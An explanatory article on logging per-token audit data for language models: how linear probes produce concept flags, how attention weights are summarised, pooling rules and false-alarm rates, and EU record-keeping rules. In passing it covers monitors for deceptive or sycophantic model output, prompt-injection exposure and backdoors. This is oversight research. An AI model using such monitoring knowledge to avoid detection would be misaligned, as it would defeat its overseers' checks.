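# Concept Probes and Attention Summaries in Per-Token Audit Records of Language Models

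## What a per-token audit record contains

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A per-token audit record is the entry an operator stores for one generated token so that someone can later review how the model produced it. Besides the token itself, the entry can include how probable the token was, which alternatives were nearly as probable, whether small classifiers called probes detected a given concept in the model's internal numbers, and which earlier tokens received the most attention. Engineers have built each of these parts separately, but the record that combines them is still a design, and no standard defines it.

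The probe results (concept flags) and the list of attended tokens (the attention summary) are the parts of the record that seem to offer evidence about the model's reasoning. How much evidence they provide depends on what the numbers measure, which depends on how the model computes a token.

### How a transformer produces one token

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers. The model first looks up each token's vector, a list of several thousand numbers, in an embedding table. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its outputs. Apart from some rescaling steps, each layer first replaces the stream's current value x with x + attention(x), then replaces this new x with x + MLP(x). An activation is a vector that the model computes at one layer for one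 token. Probes most often use the residual stream after a given layer.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. A head turns the current token's vector into a query, and the vector of every token up to and including the current one into a key and a value. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, then converts the scores into attention weights between 0 and 1 that add to 1. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) writes the whole operation as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12.

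The MLP block then transforms each token's vector independently of the others. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a second softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The serving software either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. It appends the chosen token to the text, and the process starts again.

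A model computes each token at the position before it. If the text so far ends in "within", the vectors at "within" produce the probabilities for the next token, which has no activations of its own until the model runs again to predict the token after it. An operator therefore has to decide which vectors to record in each token's entry, since two records could use the same probe but apply it one position apart. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), a paper on detecting false answers, takes its probabilities from the positions that predict the answer tokens. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library for running probes inside live serving systems, with separate settings for the last prompt token and the first generated token.

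### An illustrative record

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service assistant whose instructions allow returns within 30 days of delivery. A customer writes that they bought headphones six weeks ago, that the box is still sealed, and that they want their money back. The assistant has so far answered "Yes, you can return the headphones for a full refund within", and the next token is "60". The table below shows what the entry for that token might look like, using invented values.

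| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Token | "60", at position 268 |
| Probability | 0.46 |
| Leading alternatives | "30" (0.41), "14" (0.05), "90" (0.03) |
| Factuality concern | score 0.81, threshold 0.70: flag |
| Policy tension | score 0.34, threshold 0.70: no flag |
| Attended positions | 0, the marker that opens the text (0.38); 74, "30" in the shop's policy (0.11); 231, "six" in the customer's message (0.07); 267, "within" (0.06); 266, "refund" (0.05) |
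| Model | refund assistant, version 4.2; temperature 1.0 |
| Probes | factuality 1.3 and policy 2.0, both at layer 18 |
| Capture | live, from the original run |

A concept flag records that a probe's score for a concept passed a set threshold. The factuality concern flag is meant to mark text that is likely to be false or unsupported, and the policy tension flag is meant to mark a conflict between the customer's request and the rules the model was given or trained on. A factuality concern score of 0.81 can be read as an 81% chance that the statement is false only if someone has checked the probe's scores against known cases.

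The five attention weights add up to 0.67, and the other 263 positions share the remaining 0.33. The largest weight is on the marker that opens the text. Opening tokens are often attention sinks, which receive much attention but contribute little content, so the top entry in the list may be the least informative.

The scores have no fixed meaning without the version fields, because a retrained probe or a lower threshold would change which tokens are flagged even if the model stayed the same. The capture field records whether activations were saved during the original run or computed later by running the stored text through the model again, since a rerun may not match the original. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents that use tools, labels each activation according to whether it came from the exact text the model had processed or from a reconstructed prompt. If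 the reconstructed prompt differs from the original text, an apparent signal may be a product of the reconstruction.

### Three questions for a reviewer

The refund entry raises three questions that need different evidence: whether the model retrieved the 30-day rule, whether it represented 60 as wrong, and whether it wrote 60 despite representing it as wrong.

The probe scores are evidence about what information was present. If a probe can predict a concept from activations, the concept is decodable, whether or not the model uses it. A high score from a reliable factuality probe would suggest that something in the layer-18 vector distinguishes this statement from well-supported ones. It would not show whether any later layer used that difference.

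Attention weights are the natural evidence for which parts of the context the model used. A weight of 0.11 on the policy's "30" means that this position received 11% of the attention, averaged over the chosen heads and layers. But after the first layer, the vector at that position also carries information from the words before it, so the weight is better evidence of which position the model used than of what information it took from there.

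Identifying what caused a token requires a comparison, and a record of a single run contains none. The usual way to get one is an intervention, which changes an input or an internal quantity and measures the effect on the output. A reviewer could delete the policy sentence, or alter the activation along the direction that the probe measures, and see whether the probability of "60" changes from 0.46. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the output. Chance is also part of the explanation here, because the correct figure, "30", had a probability of 0.41, and a second run of the same computation could easily have produced it.

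Accuracy tests of probes mostly concern whether a concept was present. Mathematical results limit what one can infer from attention weights about what the model read. Interventions are the most direct test of cause.

In the accuracy tests, the hit rate is the share of true cases that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. AUC (AUROC in some papers) is the chance that the detector scores a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The false-alarm rate is especially important in a per-token record because even a rate of 1% per token would produce about two flags, on average, in a harmless answer of 180 tokens.

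### Why text and ordinary logs may not be enough

The customer in the example reads "60 days", stated confidently, and can't tell from the text that "30" was nearly as probable, because sampling discards the alternatives. This is the simplest argument for recording more than the text.

Filters that classify prompts and answers work with any model, as Khatri notes, but they have only text to go on, and those that check an answer as it streams out do so in chunks. A probe uses the model's activations instead and can run at every token, in principle before the problematic words appear. Some evidence suggests that this difference can matter. In *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems*, Sisodia (2026) surveys work by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, whose probes extracted simple statements, such as a person's occupation, from activations. Under prompt injection, planted backdoors and gender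 bias, these statements were more faithful to the input than the model's own answers.

Text can still be useful for monitoring, though. The same survey reports an OpenAI evaluation in which monitoring a model's written reasoning worked far better, in nearly all settings, than monitoring its actions alone. Where a model writes out its reasoning, an internal signal is worth recording only if it adds information to that text. Khatri claims only that probes and text filters complement each other, which seems right.

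An ordinary log has one entry per model call rather than one per token. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describe what a program may log when it calls a model. An entry can include the model requested, the model that answered, the temperature, the random seed, the reason generation stopped, and the number of tokens in and out. Prompts, answers, system instructions and tool definitions are opt-in, and the documentation warns that the first three may contain sensitive information. The inference fields don't include activations, attention weights or per-token probabilities. If the opt-in fields were recorded for the refund answer, the log would contain everything the customer and the assistant wrote, but it would not show the near-tie between "60" and "30".

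Organisations also need records that cover more than a single call. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a time-ordered ledger of the decisions around a model: which data trained it, who approved its release, and what changed and when. The ledger is meant to be tamper-evident, which engineers can achieve by, for example, chaining each entry to a hash of the one before. In one scenario, similar to the refund case, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. Investigators need to know which fine-tuned version was live, which prompt templates and sampling settings were active, and who had authorised them. The ledger would contain this information, which per-token scores lack, but it would not show which words in the chatbot's answer had been doubtful. An investigator could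 connect the two using the model and probe versions in the per-token record.

Only someone who runs the model can record its activations and attention weights. Outsiders who use a closed model through an API can record at most the token's probability and the alternative tokens, and often not even those. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained first-token probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the other closed endpoints it tested either rejected the request or returned answers without usable probabilities.

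### What record-keeping law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must cover events that help identify when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support monitoring after it reaches the market, and let deployers monitor its operation.

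These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set them to start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The Annex III duties had been due on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For most systems on the market before the new dates, the duties apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A shop's refund assistant would probably fall outside both annexes.

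Article 12 requires records from remote biometric identification systems to include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It sets no minimum contents for other systems, and the compliance guide *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data they should record.

Logging events differs from storing activations. An event is something that happens at a particular time, such as a request, a tool call or an operator's override, and a concept flag could count as one. The activations behind the flag are raw measurements, which take up far more space. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, the residual stream alone takes about 262 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, or about 47 megabytes for a 180-token answer. So Khatri's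 library logs the probes' signals and verdicts, and records only the shape and number format of the underlying vectors. A company could meet Article 12 without storing any activations. Storing them would not ensure compliance, because the company might still fail to log other events, such as changes it made to the system.

### Existing tools that come close

*TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026), an open-source system for studying how models write code, already displays much of the illustrative record on screen. At each step it records the chosen token's probability and rank, the leading alternatives, the attention weights and several measures of uncertainty. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, about 0.78 for the "60" in the refund example. Margin confidence is the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, only 0.05 in that example. Entropy measures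 how widely the probability is spread over all candidates.

Clicking a token in TokenScope shows the earlier tokens it attended to and the later tokens that attended to it. The settings panel has a field for the attention layer and, in the example shown, is set to keep the top ten sources. TokenScope also computes a token's attention mass, the average weight it receives from the tokens generated after it. Because this average depends on later tokens, a system that writes each entry as the token is generated would have to add it afterward.

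The tool also lets a user intervene in a basic way, by replacing any generated token and letting the model continue from there. In one demonstration, the model writes a sorting function, the user changes "return" to "print", and the display shows the original and new continuations side by side. This tests how a token affects the text that follows, but not what caused the model to generate it. TokenScope has no concept probes, and Esmaeili presents it as an analysis tool that is slower than production systems.

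Other published work records per-token probe scores without the model's attention, or combines probes and attention for a different purpose. Khatri's library runs probes token by token on live traffic but does not capture attention weights. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) combines a probe with the entropy of attention at the last token to judge a whole answer, and does not keep track of which positions were attended to. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) prints a deception score for every token in an example. Elsewhere it prints attention weights, but these are the probe's own weights, which determine how much each token counts towards the probe's score. They do not show where the language model's heads attended. A reviewer could easily confuse the two kinds of weights if they appeared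 in the same file.

The closest match is OrigaMI, a serving system built by Blum and colleagues that lets operators install several monitoring programs and switch them on for individual requests. One of the programs tested is a probe for false answers that uses the activations of a single layer. Another, meant to detect attempts to bypass a model's safety training, uses a short list of attention weights, each stored with its token, head and layer. Both parts of the record are therefore available in one production-style engine. But Blum and colleagues use them for detection and steering while the model runs, and do not propose saving them together for each token for later review. As of December 2026, no published system appears to do that.

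## How a probe turns activations into a concept flag

To build a probe, developers decide what the concept covers, collect examples with and without it, and run them through the language model. They save the activations from one place in the network and fit the probe to tell the two groups apart, leaving the language model unchanged. Then they set a threshold for the probe's score. The serving software computes this score for each new token and writes a flag whenever it passes the threshold.

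Two teams could follow these steps carefully and still build factuality flags that give different results for the refund answer, because each step involves a choice, and the word "factuality" is too imprecise to determine it.

### From an activation to a score

Most probes use logistic regression, which turns an activation vector h into a score between 0 and 1:

score = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h. The dot product w · h is the sum of each weight times its matching number, and b is a constant called the bias. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts any number z into a value between 0 and 1.

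Real activations have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. If w = (1.2, −0.8, 0.5), b = −0.4 and h = (0.9, 0.2, 0.6), the sum is 1.08 − 0.16 + 0.30 − 0.40 = 0.82, and the sigmoid of 0.82 is 0.69. This is just below the threshold of 0.70 from the refund entry, so the token is not flagged, though it would be with a threshold of 0.5.

Training finds w and b by penalising wrong scores. If the concept is present in the example above, the penalty is −ln(0.69), or about 0.36. If it is absent, the penalty is −ln(0.31), or about 1.18. An optimiser adjusts w and b to minimise the total penalty over all examples. With thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred examples, a probe can easily fit chance patterns in its training data, so developers often add a second penalty for large weights. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) describes a probe trained this way to detect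 text that its source document doesn't support.

The difference-of-means probe needs no optimiser. Its developers average the activations of the positive examples (μ⁺) and of the negative examples (μ⁻), and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score is θ · h, which measures how far an activation lies in the direction from the negative average to the positive one. Suppose the positive average is (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) and the negative average is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Then θ is (0.6, −0.4, 0.2), and the activation from the first example scores 0.58. The score is not a probability and has no natural cut-off. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) puts the threshold midway between the average scores of the two groups. Here the threshold is 0.26, and the token gets a flag because its score is higher.

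Neither method is always the better detector. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compared them on Llama-3.1-8B, using test data that differed from the training data. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, with best AUCs of 0.72 and 0.77, compared with 0.70 and 0.74 for difference-of-means. For sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, a difference-of-means probe had the highest AUC, 0.88.

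More complicated probes seem to add little. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* compared linear probes with small neural networks on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the AUCs never differed by more than 0.01. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), the linear probe did better than the neural networks, with an average AUC of 0.964.

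Choosing a threshold partly means deciding which errors matter more. A cut-off of 0.5 flags the concept whenever the score rates it more likely present than absent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose each threshold on a separate set of examples by minimising a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. An operator more worried about missed attacks could use the same probe with a lower threshold and get many more flags.

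### Choosing the site and the layer

Each layer of a transformer produces several vectors that a probe could use. The table gives their lengths in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 heads per layer.

| Site | What the vector contains | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Single head | The mix of values that one attention head collected from the tokens it attended to | 128 |
| Attention output | The combined result of all the layer's heads, which the layer adds to the residual stream | 4,096 |
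| MLP output | The result of transforming the token's own vector, which the layer also adds to the residual stream | 4,096 |
| Residual stream | The token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far | 4,096 |

The residual stream accumulates the output of every earlier block, so a signal that is clear in one block's output may be harder to find in the sum. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested three of these sites with probes for requests about biological and chemical weapons. They scored the probes with a version of AUC that gives extra weight to low false-alarm rates. For chemical weapons, probes on MLP outputs scored 7 to 12 percentage points higher than probes on the residual stream on all three models. For biological weapons the gaps were smaller, and probes on attention outputs were best on two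 of the models.

Other concepts show less of a difference. *HalluTracer* (2026) compared a selected attention head with the residual stream for predicting whether an answer will be true. The AUCs differed by at most 0.005 on two datasets, and the residual stream did better on a third. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) found a small advantage for MLP blocks over attention in detecting unsupported text. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found the signal concentrated in a few middle-layer heads. A developer has to test the sites for each concept and model.

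The best layer also varies by concept. *Probing and Steering* selected layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations, all in the same model. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable* found that the signal for false answers peaked near layer 14 of that model. The refund entry uses layer 18 for both of its probes. Using one layer is convenient for the operator, but layer 18 may not be the best for either concept.

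A flag needs to include its site and layer because the probe's weights only work on the kind of vectors they were fitted to. A residual-stream probe applied to the MLP output would still produce a number between 0 and 1, but it would be meaningless. The refund entry gives a layer but no site, so a reviewer could not be sure of recomputing its scores correctly.

Even "residual stream, layer 18" can be ambiguous. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable* counts the embedding as layer 0, so its layer 18 is layer 17 in software that counts the first layer as 0. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) takes the residual stream before a rescaling step called layer normalisation, and *A Single Direction of Truth* takes it afterwards. He et al. avoid choosing a layer by joining the activations of all layers into one long vector. The record for such a probe should name the whole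 set of layers.

The token position at which the probe reads activations also matters. CH-Wang and colleagues score a token using the activations computed after the model has taken that token as input. They note that the signal could appear before the model writes the wrong word, or only after it has processed what it wrote.

### What "factuality concern" could mean

A flag's name doesn't show which examples its developers counted as positive. For the factuality concern flag, the positive examples could be false statements, statements that the supplied documents don't support, or statements the model was uncertain about. A statement often fits all three descriptions, as "60" does in the refund answer, but it can also fit only one or two.

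If the shop had cut its return period from 60 days to 30 but left the old policy in the assistant's instructions, the answer "60" would be false but supported by them. If the assistant had added that EU law lets consumers cancel most online purchases within 14 days, that statement would be true but unsupported by the instructions. A model can also be almost certain of a wrong figure or nearly undecided about a correct one.

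CH-Wang and colleagues trained their probes to detect text that the source didn't support, whether or not it was false. Annotators compared each output with its source and marked the shortest stretch of words that would have to change. A token counted as positive if at least two of three annotators had marked it. The annotators' agreement on whether an output contained such an error was only moderate, at 0.39 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes detected contradictions of the source less reliably than claims the source didn't mention. The "60" in the refund answer contradicts its source, so it is the harder kind to detect.

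*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained token-level probes on names, dates and other specific details. It counted a detail as hallucinated if the evidence failed to support it or if there was too little information to judge. A flag from this probe may therefore mean only that a fact-checker couldn't determine whether the detail was true.

Semantic entropy probing, which *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) lists among earlier detectors, trains a probe to predict how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question several times. The training labels come from comparing these answers with each other, so they don't require fact-checking. Such a probe would be useful for finding guesses, but a low score wouldn't show that an answer is true, because a model that repeats the same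 mistake every time would also get a low score.

Even developers who agree to detect false answers can label them differently. One quick method marks an answer as correct if its words match a reference answer, so it could mark "one month" as wrong when the reference is "30 days". *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that labels based on word matching can often make probes worse, and recommends judging whether the answer's meaning is correct.

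The kinds of falsehood in the training data also affect what a probe can detect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of true and false statements. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others but failed to detect sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the domains did well on every dataset, so the failure came at least partly from the choice of examples. An operator worried about an assistant that tells customers what they want to hear would need examples of that behavior in the training set.

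### What "policy tension" could mean

Policy tension is even less specific, because its positive examples could be harmful requests, requests the model is about to refuse, or prompts with conflicting instructions.

Kramár and colleagues label prompts by whether they seek help with a cyberattack. The difficult negatives are requests from people defending their own systems, which can look almost the same as requests for help with an attack. The label describes what the user wants, not how the model will respond.

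A refusal probe would instead take its labels from the model's behaviour, with requests the model went on to decline as positive examples. If the model refused too readily, the probe would learn to flag harmless requests. An accurate refusal probe would also stay below its threshold on a harmful request that someone had tricked the model into complying with.

The closest published example of a probe for conflicting instructions is probably the one in *Your Agentic LLMs*. It detects whether an AI agent has been exposed to an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in material the agent reads, such as a web page. This is narrower than a conflict between a customer and a shop, since the customer in the refund example isn't hiding anything or attacking anyone.

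These differences change how a reviewer should interpret the refund entry, where a policy tension score of 0.34 produced no flag. A harmful-request probe would have been right not to flag it, because the customer's request is harmless. A refusal probe would also have been right, because the assistant agreed to the refund. But a probe for conflicting instructions would have missed a real conflict, because the customer wanted a refund after six weeks and the instructions allowed 30 days.

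### How one team built probes for four concepts

Collecting good examples is harder than fitting the probe, because the probe can separate the two groups by almost any accidental difference between them. *Probing and Steering* built its deception examples from 306 true facts, each with its last five words removed so that either an honest or a deceptive ending remained possible. Each fact appeared once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe could use only the activations from the fact itself, since the word "deceptive" in the instruction would have made the groups trivial to tell apart.

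In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) took similar care with four abstract concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They first defined each one, then revised the definition two or three times after finding that they were labelling examples by features it didn't mention. Their revised definition of ambition was a character's desire to reach a goal, a result or a higher status through effort, skill or courage.

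They then used 30,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, as templates. For each template, GPT-4o wrote one passage with the concept and one without it, keeping roughly the same sentence structure. For example, a template beginning "I want the girls to understand this" led to "I aim to reach a million followers this year" for the passage with ambition and "I need the followers to see this" for the one without. The team removed pairs that named the concept outright, so no example of envy could contain "envious" or "jealous".

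GPT-4o didn't always write what the prompt asked for, so the team had it label every passage again and kept only the pairs whose two passages got different labels. To check this labelling, four people labelled passages for ambition and envy, with an agreement of 0.75 on the scale described above, and one person labelled passages for investigation and democracy. After the team dropped the doubtful cases, GPT-4o matched the human labels for 92% to 98% of the passages, depending on the concept.

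| Concept | Examples | GPT-4o's agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 11,854 | 98% |
| Investigation | 8,296 | 92% |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 92% |
| Envy | 15,350 | 93% |

The team trained linear probes on every layer of seven open models, using either the activation at the passage's last token or the average activation over all its tokens. On Llama-3-8B, the last-token probe for ambition classified 81% of test passages correctly at layer 1, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32, compared with 50% for guessing. When the team compressed the activations so that the probe had 80 weights instead of 4,096, its accuracy on those layers was still 80% to 88%. Accuracy fell to about 50% when they shuffled the labels or randomised the input tokens, which suggests that the probes depended on real information in the activations.

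The high accuracy is less impressive because a probe that used the average of the embeddings, before the model had done any computation, already reached 87% for ambition. That average reflects which words appear but not their order or context. So the two groups still differed in vocabulary, despite the matched sentences, and word choice could explain much of what the later probes detected. Abdelwahab and colleagues also acknowledge that one generator wrote both the training and the test passages, so the accuracy may be lower on other text.

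Their second experiment is closer to what a per-token record would need. For each concept, they generated 50 stories of 32 sentences, in which only two sentences, placed between paragraphs, expressed the concept. They ran the probe at every word. Averaged over the 50 stories, the last-token score for ambition rose above 0.5 during those two sentences and fell back below it afterwards. When they used a running average of all the activations so far, the pattern disappeared because the many unrelated words diluted the few relevant ones.

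### From token scores to a verdict on the answer

A reviewer with thousands of answers to check will want one verdict per answer before looking at individual tokens. Combining the token scores into one result is called pooling. The table applies five common pooling rules to the same invented pre-sigmoid scores: −2.0, −1.5, 3.0, −1.0 and −2.5. A result above 0 counts as a detection.

| Pooling rule | How it works | Result |
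|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average all the scores | −0.8 |
| Maximum | Take the highest score | 3.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | Average each pair of neighbouring scores and take the highest average | 1.0 |
| Exponential moving average | Starting from 0, average each new score with the running value, and take the highest value reached | 0.9 |
| Attention-weighted | Average the scores with learned weights, here 0.05, 0.05, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.10 | 1.6 |

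Every rule except the mean detects the single high score. A moving average is a compromise because an isolated spike raises it less than several high scores in a row do. Kramár and colleagues found that attention-weighted pooling can also fail on very long inputs.

The best rule depends on where the evidence appears in the text. In *Probing and Steering*, the sycophantic and candid replies followed a template and differed mainly in their final words, so probes on the last token did best. Whether a situation is high-stakes depends on the whole conversation, so the rules that used every token did best. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics in text. The last token worked best for environmental topics, and the maximum worked best for the other two.

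Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, make a more general case for using the maximum. They compared the scores of tokens labelled as part of a concept with those of tokens from samples without it, in both text and images. The two sets of scores mostly overlapped. In one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept scored higher than 98% of the tokens that didn't. But most images with the concept contained at least one of these high-scoring tokens, which Goldberg and colleagues call SuperActivators.

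Using only the highest score in each sample improved detection on all six datasets in the paper's main comparison. The measure was F1, which combines the hit rate with the share of detections that are correct and has a maximum of 1. For emotions in text, F1 was 0.45, compared with 0.35 for the best alternative. For the parts of an argument in student essays, it was 0.64, compared with 0.55. Detection was usually best when the threshold admitted only the top 5% to 10% of the scores within a concept. A lower threshold caught more of the concept's tokens but also included too many unrelated ones.

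Their explanation is that some attention heads both look for a concept and add more of it to the residual stream. In a simplified model of such a head, each token's concept score s changes as follows:

new sᵢ = sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = softmax(γ sᵢ sⱼ)

The constants λ and γ set the strength of the head. A token with a high score attends more to other high-scoring tokens, so its own score rises more. Take ten tokens with scores of 1, 0.5 and eight zeros, and set both constants to 1. After one step the scores are about 1.29, 0.71 and 0.15. The gap between the top two scores has grown from 0.5 to 0.58, and the gap between the lower two from 0.5 to 0.56. Over several layers the highest scores move further from the rest. With enough layers, attention concentrates so heavily on the extremes that the top tokens become nearly equal, though Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models have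 too few layers to reach that point. When they disabled heads of this kind, the gap between the top scores and the others shrank more than when they disabled random heads.

A reviewer reading a per-token record should therefore expect flags on only a few tokens of a false passage, and the unflagged words around them may be just as wrong.

One high score is not always good evidence. He et al. found that probes relying on a few high-scoring tokens raised false alarms when biologists discussed dangerous organisms for legitimate reasons. Their alternative averages scores over 16-token windows, then averages the eight highest window scores, so a single technical term has little effect on the final score. They also trained the probe to give steadier scores on harmless conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their full method raised the hit rate by about 36% over the strongest comparable probe.

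The two results conflict less than they seem to. Both methods ignore most of the text, since eight windows contain at most 128 tokens, about 4% of a typical conversation of roughly 3,000 tokens in the weapons data. But the methods have to detect different things. A single word can reveal an emotion but usually not a harmful intention, and the harmless conversations in He and colleagues' tests contained many of the same words as the harmful ones.

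### How false alarms add up

Under the maximum rule, longer answers are more likely to be falsely flagged, because every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If a probe wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless tokens, a harmless answer of 800 tokens will contain an average of 800 × 0.005 = 4 false flags. If the tokens were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.995⁸⁰⁰, or about 98%.

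Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their scores tend to rise and fall together and false flags come in clusters. A harmless answer still gets four false flags on average, but it is less likely to get any than if tokens were independent. For example, if the flags always came in groups of four, there would be one group per answer on average, and about 63% of harmless answers would contain at least one. That is still far too many for a reviewer to read.

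Under the maximum rule, a probe with independent errors must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless token in 80,000 to keep false alarms to 1% of 800-token answers. This is a reason to use whole answers to set the answer-level threshold, as Goldberg and colleagues do, rather than derive it from a per-token error rate.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the problem is. If 1% of 100,000 tokens are wrong, a probe with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 700 of the 1,000 wrong tokens and 4,950 of the other 99,000. Only 700 of the 5,650 flags, or about 12%, are correct.

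This problem often doesn't show up on test sets because half of their examples are positive, as in the data for ambition and envy. On a balanced set, about 93% of the same probe's flags would be correct. If the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 0.5% and the hit rate stayed at 70%, the share of correct flags on the 100,000 tokens would rise to about 59%. Raising the threshold would lower the false-alarm rate, but it would normally lower the hit rate too, so an improvement of that size usually requires a better probe.

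## How attention is reduced to a few positions and weights

A concept flag condenses one vector into a score, but an attention summary condenses the weights of thousands of attention heads into a list short enough to read. The designer chooses which heads to include, how to combine their weights and how many positions to list. These choices can change which token is listed first, even though the model's computation is the same.

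### What one head computes

With q, k and v standing for a token's query, key and value in one head, the weight that position i gives to position j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₙ exp(qᵢ · kₙ / √d)

where n runs over all positions up to and including i, and d is the length of each key. The head's output is Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ. Queries and keys therefore determine how much each position counts, while the values determine what it contributes.

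Dividing by √d stops long vectors from producing extreme weights. If d is 64 and the query's dot products with two keys are 16 and 0, dividing by 8 gives 2 and 0, and the first token gets 88% of the attention instead of more than 99.999%.

Each head then multiplies its output by its own part of an output matrix, and the layer adds up the results. Every attention weight in this sum multiplies a vector, but a typical summary records the weights without the vectors.

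Storing all the attention weights is rarely practical. With 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and 10,000 earlier tokens, the model computes 80 × 64 × 10,000 = 51.2 million weights for each new token. At two bytes each, they take about 102 megabytes, or about 18 gigabytes for a 180-token answer. A list of eight positions takes 48 bytes, with four bytes for each position and two for each weight. Fast attention code never stores the full set of weights, so even the short list requires extra computation.

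### Choosing layers, heads and a way to combine them

The choice of layers matters because attention can be spread widely in one layer and concentrated in another. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured the entropy of attention in several small models. In OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, it fell from 3.91 in layer 1 to 0.79 in layer 23, equivalent to going from an even split over about 50 tokens to one over about 2. LLaMA-3.2-1B had no such steady trend, and its attention was most concentrated in layer 3 and most spread out in layer 8. A summary of OPT-1.3B's late layers would show attention concentrated on a few tokens, regardless of how the early layers had distributed it.

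The next choice is how to combine the heads. Suppose four heads attend to four tokens: the first token of a text, "not", "refund" and a comma. Three heads have the weights (0.85, 0.03, 0.02, 0.10) and the fourth has (0.10, 0.80, 0.05, 0.05). The table shows the result of combining them with three simple rules.

| Rule | First token | "not" | "refund" | Comma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
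| Sum | 2.65 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Maximum | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The mean is easy to interpret because its weights still add up to 1, but it can hide a specialised head. If one of 5,120 heads gave "not" a weight of 0.80 and the rest gave it 0, the mean would be about 0.00016, and "not" would probably be left off the list.

The sum ranks the tokens in the same order as the mean, but its size depends on the number of heads. *X-raying a Transformer Forward Pass*, a blog post about a tool for recording attention, adds up the weights from every layer and head of a small Qwen model. For a prompt about Paris, the first token scored 166 and "Paris" scored 31. For a prompt about the capital of Myanmar, which the model answered wrongly, the first token scored 173. The top entry was nearly the same for a right and a wrong answer, so a reviewer would have learned little about either from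 it.

Taking the maximum weight across heads preserves the specialised head's attention, but it doesn't show whether one head or a thousand attended to the token. The maximums also don't add up to 1 across positions, so the summary can't give a meaningful figure for the share of attention it omits. The attack detector that Blum and colleagues ran in OrigaMI keeps heads separate by storing a few selected weights with their heads and layers. This is more precise, but a reviewer would need to know what each head normally does.

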